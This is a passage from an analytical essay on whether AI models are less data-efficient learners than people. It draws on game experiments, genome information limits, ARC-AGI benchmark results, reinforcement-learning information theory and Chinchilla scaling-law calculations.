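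The figure of 20 minutes is also rough. The researchers set a limit of 30 minutes, and so many people gave up on the fully masked version that they had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25, so the average probably leaves out the slowest players. The program's average also leaves out its failed runs.

The experiment also cannot separate evolved knowledge from knowledge learned earlier in life. Dubey and colleagues observe that the expectations that mattered most also appear earliest in infants, who have a basic notion of objects by two months and begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, but recognise individual objects quickly only at around 18 to 24 months. This early appearance fits an inborn notion of objects, but a two-month-old has already had hundreds of hours to learn one.

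### A program with the knowledge built in

The reverse test is to give a program human-like expectations and see whether it then learns as fast as people. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, compared 300 people with such a program, EMPA, on 90 Atari-style games. Every object was a plain coloured block, so the people could not recognise a key or a monster either. They still usually finished within 1,000 actions.

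EMPA starts with a language for describing games. A description lists the kinds of object and how each moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what wins or loses the game. The program uses Bayes' rule to find the description that best explains what it has seen. It explores by bringing together kinds of object it has not yet seen touch, and it plans by using its best description so far to simulate the game.

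With only ten kinds of object, the language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games, and EMPA starts by assigning them all equal probability. Its prior knowledge is what the language rules out, such as objects that affect each other without touching. Narrowing 3.6 × 10³⁷ games to one takes about 125 halvings, which helps explain how a few hundred actions can be enough.

Tsividis and colleagues measured efficiency by the share of levels a player completed and the number of levels completed per action. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and higher than people's on about two-thirds of them. DDQN, a standard deep-learning program for such games, was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and over 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 actions. DDQN took 250,000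 actions to finish two levels and had not finished the other three after a million.

The second premise is about what explains human speed, and EMPA shows that in simple games the right expectations can produce that speed without an exotic learning rule. EMPA is not a deep-learning system, so its success doesn't show that a neural network with the same knowledge would learn as fast, but the premise doesn't depend on that.

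A more serious problem is that EMPA's prior knowledge fits the test so well. The researchers wrote the games in the same language that EMPA uses to describe them. EMPA also receives a list of objects, positions and collisions, which people have to work out from a screen. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in environments that fit its prior knowledge less closely.

EMPA differs from DDQN in how it explores and plans, as well as in what it knows. When the researchers replaced its exploration with random moves, or removed parts of its planning, it failed about as often as DDQN. The program had to use its knowledge of objects to decide what to try next, as well as have that knowledge. The whole difference of 100 to 10,000 times therefore can't be attributed to prior knowledge.

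### What fits in a genome

People wrote EMPA's prior knowledge by hand, but a child's would have to come through the genome, which can hold only about 0.75 gigabytes. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each can carry 2 bits because it is one of four kinds. (*The data black hole at the center of AI* gives 3 gigabytes because it allows a whole byte per base pair.) Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, these take up 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times what the genome can hold.

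Patel adds that only 1 to 2 percent of the genome codes for proteins. That figure makes the limit look tighter than it is, because some of the remaining DNA controls when and where genes are active. But much of the genome is needed to build and run cells of every kind, not brain cells in particular.

The genome is also too small to list the brain's connections. Zador counts 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. It takes 37 bits to specify which neuron a connection leads to, so a full list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing the brain instead of a list.

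However, a network may need far less information than its number of connections suggests. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) trained small networks to act as a genome for a larger one. With 1,973 parameters, these generated the 636,010 parameters of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The generated network got 94 percent of new digits right with no further training, compared with 98 percent for an ordinary trained network. For a simple video game, compression by a factor of about 3,500 barely reduced performance.

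So a ratio of 13,000 doesn't by itself prove that the genome can't hold anything like pretrained parameters. But recognising digits is a regular task that compresses well, while a language model also stores names, dates and the meanings of words, which no short rule can regenerate. Evolution couldn't have put most of this knowledge in the genome anyway, because languages change within centuries and Python is too recent to have affected how many children our ancestors had. This seems a better argument than the one about storage, because it would hold even if the genome were much larger.

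Shuvaev and colleagues also tested how much inherited parameters help a network learn. On a collection of colour photographs, networks with compressed starting parameters began with higher scores but then improved no faster than an ordinary network trained to the same score. Transferring compressed parameters from these photographs to pictures of house numbers worked better. Training took about one pass through the data instead of 20, which was as good as starting from the full set of parameters, although the compressed version was 92 times smaller. But parameters inherited from handwritten digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothes. A small genome can evidently carry general features that speed up later learning, provided that the new task resembles the old one.

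### Evolved reward functions

Even if the genome can't hold what an adult knows, it can hold instructions for learning it: an architecture, learning rules and reward functions, which determine what the brain treats as success. Patel accepts this. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that such instructions should be useful far beyond the conditions in which they evolved. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the same learning algorithm can train networks to master either game. Similarly, the human learning algorithm evolved for hunting on the savanna, yet it also lets people learn string theory.

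After this reply, the question for the second premise is whether evolution mainly supplied knowledge or a better way of learning. If it mainly supplied knowledge, developers can replace that knowledge with pretraining, and the comparison with children is unfair. If it mainly supplied a better way of learning, then that is what AI lacks, as Patel concludes.

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who once worked at DeepMind, told Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that he puts most weight on reward functions. Developers usually train networks on one mathematically simple objective, such as predicting the next token. Marblestone suspects that evolution gave the brain many objectives, for different regions and stages of development, which together amount to a curriculum. These objectives would take up little of the genome. Patel compares each to a line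 of code, and a thousand lines of 50 characters take up 50 kilobytes, less than a ten-thousandth of the genome.

Evolution could not foresee what a person would need to care about. Marblestone's answer to this problem comes from Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into a part that learns, chiefly the cortex, and an older part that steers it with inborn reactions. The steering part may make us flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards us. Another group of neurons learns to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex represents, including the word "spider". After that, hearing that there is a spider on your back is enough to trigger the reaction, so a crude inborn reaction extends to situations that no ancestor ever met.

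Marblestone's evidence comes from surveys of cell types, mostly in mice. The steering regions contain many more unusual kinds of cell than the cortex does, as one would expect if the genome specifies their wiring in detail and the cortex relies on learning. The surveys show where the genome's instructions are concentrated, but not that those instructions make learning more data-efficient. Marblestone calls the idea a hunch and doesn't know how much of the genome it would need.

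The game experiments give some support to the idea that curiosity explains part of the difference between people and programs. Dubey and colleagues used a program with a reward for curiosity, and it finished a game that a standard program without that reward came nowhere near finishing in 10 million steps. But it needed over a thousand times as many actions as people did, so this simple kind of curiosity accounts for only a small part of the difference.

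Rewards could matter more for learning words. Marblestone suggests that children spend their first years partly on becoming able to notice eye contact and communicate. A child who finds it rewarding to follow a parent's gaze will more often be looking at the right thing when the parent names it. This would help with the problem that defeated the models trained on head-camera footage, where words and pictures hardly matched. Somebody would have to build such a reward into a model and train it on similar footage to find out how much data it saves.

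### Which comparisons survive

Prior knowledge distorts comparisons based on games the most. AlphaStar had to learn what attacking and defending are, which any adult knows before playing StarCraft II. The ratio of an adult's practice to that of a network starting from random parameters therefore mostly compares different things. The masking experiment shows that people are much slower when the game stops making sense to them.

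Prior experience also weakens the driving ratio as evidence of a difference in data efficiency, because people learn a great deal about the world before they learn to drive. But nobody has yet given a general learning program sixteen years of varied experience and then taught it to drive in 20 hours, so the claim that earlier experience accounts for the rest of the difference remains an assumption.

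Prior knowledge weakens the language comparison less. The comparison counts a child's experience from birth, so it omits no earlier learning, and no genome contains English vocabulary. Children may inherit a grammar, but the BabyLM results reduce the need for that explanation, because models with no inborn grammar come close to human performance when trained on about as many words as a child hears. If evolution explains why children also learn what the words refer to, it probably does so by shaping how they attend and learn, which supports Patel's conclusion more than it undermines it.

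Prior knowledge explains the difference in data efficiency least well when a pretrained model is learning one more skill, such as a new programming language in Patel's example, because the model already has prior knowledge from pretraining.

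## How trained models learn something new

The amount of data a pretrained model needs to learn a new skill depends on the method. The model can pick up the skill from its prompt (in-context learning), developers can train it further on worked examples (fine-tuning), or it can practise and have its attempts scored (reinforcement learning). In-context learning often takes no more examples than a person would need, while reinforcement learning can take thousands of attempts at a single problem. Both sides can therefore cite trained models as evidence about the second premise.

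### Three routes to a new skill

Suppose a prompt states that 3 ⊕ 1 = 7 and 2 ⊕ 5 = 9, then asks for 4 ⊕ 2. Each layer of the network passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. By the last layer, the model's representation of the question reflects the pattern in the two examples (double the first number and add the second), and the model gives 10 a high probability. Pretraining prepares a model for this because much of the text it learns to predict contains patterns that appear nowhere else, such as the names in a story or the conventions of one program.

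Fine-tuning continues training on a small, chosen set of examples. Developers might collect 1,000 requests with good answers and adjust the parameters to make each token of those answers more probable. The model can then use the skill without any instructions or examples for it in the prompt. But each adjustment has to be small to avoid damaging the network's existing abilities, so one example changes the model very little. If developers repeat the example many times, the model may memorise it without learning the skill. They usually need hundreds or thousands of examples, or a way to make many variations of a few.

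GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common reinforcement learning method. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, hundreds to thousands according to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, and a program marks each one right or wrong. GRPO compares each mark with the group's average, then makes the tokens of better-than-average attempts more probable and the tokens of worse ones less probable. If every attempt fails, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group.

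### New notations and a new language

People who program with AI see in-context learning every day. A leading model will often use an invented notation correctly after one example, call an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once, and follow a project's naming conventions within a session. These observations come from ordinary use, without a human control group, and a new interface usually resembles many older ones.

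Google ran a more careful test in 2024 with Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea that has fewer than 200 speakers and is almost absent from the web. Researchers put a grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and about 400 translated sentences into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam later tested other models and found that nearly all the benefit of such a grammar book came from its translated sentences rather than its explanations. So models may learn a language from a book differently from a person, but they don't need more material to do it.

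### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

In both tests, the model might have met something similar before. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests to rule that out. In the first version, from 2019, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid. The rule is different in every task, so remembering one should not help with the next.

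The best models have nearly solved this version and its harder successor. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The best models from Google and Anthropic are within about two points.

Some of this may come from practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colours ARC uses, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC, so the model's training data must have included a good deal of ARC material. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. After that much practice, the model would need few examples to learn a new rule.

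*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) points to a different weakness. The researchers trained an image network with only 18 million parameters, starting from random values and using no text. They placed each grid at a random size and position on a larger canvas to build in some of what sight teaches people, such as that a shape remains the same shape when it moves or grows. For each new task, they fine-tuned the network for about 70 seconds on one chip, using the task's two to four examples and flipped, rotated and recoloured copies of them. The network solved 54.5 percent of ARC-AGI-1, and an ensemble of such networks solved 60.4 percent, about the same as the average person.

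If a network this small can match people once it has suitable assumptions about pictures, people's success on ARC may come more from those assumptions than from a special ability to learn from few examples. That supports the critics of the second premise. But the network had seen a lot of ARC-style data, because Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 extra examples for each of the 400 training tasks, about 400,000 pairs in all.

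Visual assumptions also help less with harder puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, that solved about 76 percent of ARC-AGI-1 but only 17 percent of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that a model of similar size scored 35.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in this year's ARC Prize contest. The vision objection is therefore strong against ARC-AGI-1 but weaker against ARC-AGI-2, on which the large pretrained models score over 90 percent.

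### Games that count every action

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, measures data efficiency more directly. It consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable objects such as keys, much as Dubey and colleagues did in their masked platform game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished, so its statement that people can solve 100 percent of the games means that some people can solve each one.

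For each level that a model completes, the score is

S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h the number a typical successful person took, with a cap slightly above the human level. A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that completes only the easy first one, as efficiently as people do, gets 6.7 percent.

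When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5 percent, so the models were failing to finish levels as well as wasting moves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported a score of only 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Scores then rose very quickly.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard set-up (%) | Best reported set-up (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | – |
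| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | 38.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

The standard set-up discards a model's private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's higher scores come from set-ups that also keep the reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with one of these set-ups, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 52 percent fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it excludes everyone who gave up. By this measure, a trained model can now learn an unfamiliar game from less experience than a person needs. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected action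 efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

This is the best evidence against Patel's claim that models still learn inefficiently after pretraining. It took a lot of computation, because only actions count towards the score and the model can think for any length of time between them. At its highest score, GPT-6 Astra cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $340 a game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

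It is less clear how far the result carries over to other tasks. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize itself says the real world is messier. Developers have also known the format since March and could have trained their models on similar games, though ARC Prize deliberately made the secret games different from the published ones.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre. Such training could also explain Astra's larger gain, but tests of Opus 5 can't settle that.

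Suitable preparation can greatly improve a model's performance. In an early experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on a variant of one game without help, and 97.1 percent when researchers gave it hand-written software with strategies they had developed on other published games. On another game, it scored zero with or without the software.

### What a pass-or-fail mark teaches

Reinforcement learning gives the opposite impression, and a small calculation shows why it takes so many attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p, the mark on one attempt carries on average

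H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. At even odds, that is 1 bit, the most a pass-or-fail mark can carry. If the model succeeds one time in ten, the mark carries 0.47 bits, and at one time in a thousand 0.011 bits, because the model nearly always fails and another failure tells it almost nothing. A thousand attempts at those odds yield about 11 bits, roughly enough to say which of the thousand worked.

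Suppose instead that an expert writes out a solution of 1,000 tokens, and that each token carries one bit for a model that already knows the subject fairly well. The solution then carries 1,000 bits, as much as the marks on 1,000 attempts with an even chance of success, or on about 88,000 attempts with a one-in-a-thousand chance. This overstates the solution's advantage, because many of its bits concern the choice of words, while a mark is entirely about whether the method works. But word choice is very unlikely to account for the whole factor of 88,000.

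Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab made a similar estimate in 2025. If a model makes 32 attempts at each of 10,000 mathematics problems and each attempt yields one bit, the training run supplies 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. They found that reinforcement learning worked as well when they trained only a tiny add-on to the network as when they trained all its parameters, as one would expect if there is so little to store. Their example uses far fewer attempts per problem than Patel's hundreds to thousands, so reinforcement learning need not be as wasteful as the worst case in his range.

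Forty kilobytes is far too little to teach a model mathematics, but it can be enough to teach a model which of the methods it already knows to use, and when. For the same reason, reinforcement learning is a poor way to acquire a skill from nothing. If the model's chance of success is one in a million, about 999 in every 1,000 batches of 1,000 attempts will contain no successes.

### The experts behind each skill

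Developers therefore pay people to raise the model's chances of success first. As evidence of the scale of this work, Patel cites the job listings of Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply such people. They advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write market research templates. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers and scoring guides and explain their reasoning. The industry earns billions of dollars a year.

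Job listings show what developers buy, which may be more than a model needs to become competent. A new employee has to learn one firm's kind of contract, while a model sold to everyone has to handle every kind, including the rare ones, and a hundred lawyers will know more kinds than one. To measure data efficiency, somebody would have to train the same model on one expert's examples and then on a hundred experts', and compare both results with a trainee's on the same work. Patel offers no such experiment. Still, companies in fierce competition are unlikely to spend billions on examples that make no difference.

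Models of the same generation can learn an unfamiliar game in a few dozen moves but seem to need hundreds of experts to learn office work. Feedback probably explains much of this difference. A game shows the exact result of every action, so a model can test a guess at once. A badly laid-out document gives no such feedback, and the person who could object sees it only at the end. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and if it offers an exact check on answers. Scoring guides are an attempt to supply that check where none exists. The foundation adds that human reasoning isn't bound by knowledge of a field in this way, which seems too generous, since people also reason less well outside the fields they know. But a trainee can manage with a few corrections from one supervisor, and on Patel's evidence developers have not found a way to make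 models do so reliably.

### Why followers catch up within months

Patel also infers the importance of data from how quickly competitors catch up. He cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, are only four months behind the best closed ones. A competitor can collect a closed model's answers through its public interface and train on them, a process called distillation. It can't collect the developer's training tricks or architectural details. Patel argues that catching up would be harder if those were the main source of progress, so the main source must be data.

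Most estimates of the lag agree with his figure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI gives an average of three months on its index. Mozilla estimates 4.4 months, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware).

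The lag looks longer on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Followers may be copying performance on familiar kinds of question faster than they copy general ability. That would fit Patel's view of how models learn, but it would mean the followers have caught up less than he assumes.

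The calculation about rewards gives his explanation a plausible mechanism. A leading company whose model solves a problem one time in a thousand needs about a thousand attempts to find a solution. A follower can copy that solution, which carries far more information per token than a reward does. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Lambert is surprised that the closed companies' advantage in computing power has not widened their lead. This is less surprising if data matters most and is easy to copy.

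However, followers also improve their methods. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model* reports that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, says changes to its architecture made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computation and data into ability. *On Kimi K3* attributes many of the model's gains to its 2.8 trillion parameters, and judges that distillation from Anthropic's Claude clearly accounts for some of the gains but nowhere near all of them. Methods can also spread through published papers and employees who change jobs. Amazon can query the same public models as Moonshot, yet its model is almost twice as far behind. This suggests that access to a leader's answers isn't enough, although Amazon may be more careful about rivals' terms of service.

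Even if Patel is right that better data is the main source of progress, it wouldn't follow that models learn inefficiently, since a very efficient learner would also improve with better data. How quickly other companies catch up is evidence about what companies can copy from one another, but it is little evidence about how much data a model needs.

### Learning that lasts

A person can often learn to do something from one example and still do it a week later. Models have trouble doing both. In-context learning takes few examples, but it doesn't change the model's parameters. Its results exist only in the network's temporary calculations on the prompt, which disappear when the session ends, so a model that learns an office's filing rules one afternoon has to be told them again the next morning. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the parameters permanently, but they need more data.

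A model can lose what it has learned even within a session. In July, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with two changes to the set-up: it kept the model's reasoning between moves, and it summarised older material that would otherwise have been cut off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 38.3 percent with the changes, up from 7.8 percent in the official set-up. (OpenAI describes the gain as a tripling, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.) OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows that, with the changes, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level in the official set-up. Much of what had looked like an inability to learn from experience was forgetting caused by the software around the model.

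Written records are the simplest remedy. GPT-6 Astra kept compact notes on each game in a shorthand it had made up, recording where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place among the papers in the 2026 ARC Prize with a system that gives a model a complete history of what it has seen and done, which it can search by writing code. Faisal treats such software as one of the main lessons of the contest. A developer can save records like these for the next session, but the model has to find and reread the relevant parts every time because it doesn't retain them itself.

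To make learning last without written notes, developers have to store it in the model's parameters. The main obstacle is that training on new material tends to overwrite old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Hu and colleagues avoided the problem by adapting their network to each puzzle separately, so nothing it learned from one carried over to the next.

In early 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues tried to turn in-context learning into lasting learning. They used the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher does the task well because it has a worked example in its prompt. The student attempts the task without the example, and training moves its probabilities towards those the teacher gives for the same tokens, so it gradually learns to do the task without the example. In their experiments, this taught new skills more accurately than ordinary fine-tuning and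 caused much less forgetting, and one model learned several skills in a row without getting worse at the earlier ones. This is an advance on the problem of forgetting, but learning a few skills in sequence is still far from learning throughout years of work, and the method still trains on a collection of examples for each skill.

In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that closed companies could pull ahead by using reinforcement learning directly on user feedback. Such a model would keep learning after release, and the next version would retain what it learned. But it would learn from the pooled reactions of a great many people, each carrying about as little information as a pass-or-fail mark, so it would be slow to learn things specific to one workplace, such as an office's filing rules.

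## What larger models save in data

The argument's third premise is that more computation with present methods can reduce people's advantage in data efficiency only by a small factor. The most direct way to use more computation is to train a larger model, and larger models learn more from each token. A formula that DeepMind published in 2022 gives the amount of data they can save.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

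Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted one formula to the final losses:

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The size term, A / N^a, is the loss a model suffers because it has only N parameters. The data term, B / D^b, is the further loss it suffers because it has trained on only D tokens. A and B set how large the two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink. (The exponent b is the β of the simpler formula for data alone.)

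Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size and data. They concluded that the two should grow in proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. To test this formula, they trained Chinchilla, the model it is now named after, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute.

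The published constants were somewhat inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Its constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected fit agrees with the 20 used for Chinchilla itself.

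| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

Both sets of constants are now out of date because they describe the text and network design DeepMind used in 2022. The advice to balance model size and data has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) changed the original analysis in several ways and confirmed that advice.

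### What an unlimited model would save

Patel writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that even a model with infinitely many parameters would need about a tenth as much data to reach the same loss. He doesn't show the derivation, but it is short.

Start with a compute-optimal model. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so a developer who makes the model 1 percent larger at the same cost must use about 1 percent less data. The size term then falls by a percent of its value and the data term rises by b percent of its value. At the best balance, these changes cancel out:

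a × (size term) = b × (data term)

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the two together are 1 + b/a times the data term. Now let the model grow without limit. The size term vanishes, so the data term can rise to 1 + b/a times its old value before the loss is back where it started. Dividing the data by M multiplies the data term by M^b, which gives

M = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the original constants, b/a is 0.840, and 1.840 raised to the power 3.51 is 8.5. With the corrected constants, b/a is 1.052, and 2.052 raised to the power 2.73 is 7.1. Patel's 10 is a reasonable round figure. The result does not depend on A, B or E, so it is the same for compute-optimal models of any size.

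The same steps also work for a finite change in model size. This table uses the corrected constants and sets the compute-optimal model's size, data and compute to 1.

| Model size | Data needed for the same loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | about 700 | about 120 |
| 1/4 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 160 |
| Unlimited | 0.14 | Unlimited |

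The first tenfold increase in model size cuts the data needed by a factor of 3.5 and takes about three times the compute, a reasonable trade-off for anyone short of data. The next tenfold increase cuts the data by a further factor of only 1.5 and multiplies the compute by more than six.

### Why the starting point matters

The factor of 7 applies only if the starting model is compute-optimal, and many models are far from it. Developers often train a small model on much more text than the formula recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. Meta trained its smallest Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 1,900 tokens for each of its 8 billion parameters.

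By the corrected fit, that model's size term is 0.173 and its data term 0.032. If the size term vanished, the data term could grow to 6.5 times its value, and the data could shrink by a factor of about 170, to 90 billion tokens. (The original constants give a factor of 78.)

Most of this saving comes from correcting the imbalance. A compute-optimal model with the same loss would have about 34 billion parameters and need about 645 billion tokens. That is 23 times fewer tokens, and training would take less than a fifth of the compute. Increasing the model's size from there without limit would reduce the tokens needed by the usual factor of 7.

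If a leading model has the 5 trillion parameters that Patel assumes and trains on 100 trillion tokens, it is close to the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters, and a model of unlimited size would need about 8 times less data to match it. If it trains on 300 trillion tokens, the factor is 16. Patel's figure of 10 is about right for the models he has in mind, but far too low for small ones.

### Models that have to fit in a car

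Self-driving software has to run on the car's own computer, which limits the size of the neural network. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for 32 billion parameters at half a byte each if it held nothing else. A typical server for a leading language model has over 1,100 gigabytes.

The upper rows of the table show how much more data such a limit can require. A network half the best size needs 2.5 times as much data, one a quarter of the best size needs 18 times as much, and one a sixth of the best size needs about 700 times as much. Below about a seventh, the size term alone exceeds the developer's target loss, so no amount of data is enough. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms, between small models that are merely undertrained and can catch up with a larger one by training on more data, and those that could not catch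 up even with infinite data.

A company might therefore need hundreds of times as many miles simply because its network has to fit in a car. That would explain a large part of the 1,000- to 10,000-fold gap Patel finds between the companies' driving data and a teenager's experience. But these numbers come from models of text, and the constants for driving may be quite different. The extra data also needn't come from the road, since a large network in a data centre could learn from recorded drives and then supply as many practice examples as the small one needs. The car's memory would then still limit how well the software drives, but it wouldn't raise the number of real miles needed as steeply.

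If the explanation is right, a network too large to run in any car should reach the same standard from far fewer miles of driving. Waymo and Tesla could test this.

### The size of the brain

The human brain evolved under the opposite constraint. Children can't have thousands of years of experience, but their brains could evolve more synapses, the connections between neurons. The human brain has an estimated 100 trillion to 150 trillion. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 to 30 times as large as Patel's leading model, and 10 to 15 times as large as a model of 10 trillion parameters, the rumoured size of the largest. A learner with very little data and room for many parameters should be large, so perhaps people are data-efficient because their brains are big.

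The formula provides only limited support for this explanation. Making a compute-optimal model 10 to 30 times larger reduces the data it needs by a factor of 3.5 to 4.5. It is very uncertain how many parameters a synapse is worth, but this hardly affects the result. Gwern Branwen writes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that many neuroscience results are taken to mean that one synapse is worth thousands of parameters. Even at that rate, the saving would stay below the maximum factor of 7.

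According to the corrected fit, a network with 150 trillion parameters, one for each synapse in the brain, would have a loss of about 3.74 if trained on 200 million tokens of language, Patel's figure for a child. An ordinary compute-optimal model reaches that loss with 1.4 billion tokens and 54 million parameters, less than half as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2. A network a thousandth the size of the brain-sized one would need only 9 percent more data to match it. With only a child's amount of language to train on, then, the formula predicts almost no benefit from making today's models larger, and the remaining difference must come from something else.

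Two hundred million tokens is well below the smallest amount in DeepMind's experiments, so the exact figures are not very reliable. But evidence from biology also suggests that size alone doesn't explain fast learning. Gwern notes that brains can survive losing much of their tissue early in development, and that ravens and parrots, despite their small brains, show behaviour almost as complex as that of chimpanzees. If the number of synapses were what made learning fast, losing half of them in childhood should severely impair it.

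### How far the formula can be trusted

The calculation lets N go to infinity, while the largest model in the fit had 16 billion parameters. It also moves towards very little data per parameter, where the law is least reliable. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the formula described them badly. These runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of other models with similar compute. The cause is unknown. If large models do learn this badly from little data, the true saving is less than a factor of 7, but the runs may just have had poor settings.

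*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) adds that researchers calibrated the law for plentiful data and a single pass through it. A developer with a huge model and little text would make many passes, risking overfitting, in which the model learns the training text too closely.

Later formulas fit the measurements better. Farseer, which Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) derived from about 1,000 models in *Predictable Scale*, lets the data exponent depend on the model's size. In their fit, the exponent falls from about 0.31 at 1 billion parameters to 0.19 at 10 billion. For runs outside the fitted range, Farseer's average prediction error was 0.5 percent, against 2.68 percent for the Chinchilla form. The formula works for models of ordinary size, but it can't be used to answer Patel's question because its limit is meaningless. As N goes to infinity, the predicted loss falls to about 0.002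 bits per character whatever the amount of data, which would mean that an enormous model could predict English almost perfectly after reading one word.

A formula from Meta in August 2026 is more useful here. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, add the size and data terms as before but raise the sum to a fitted power, k:

L = E + (A / N^a + B / D^b)^k

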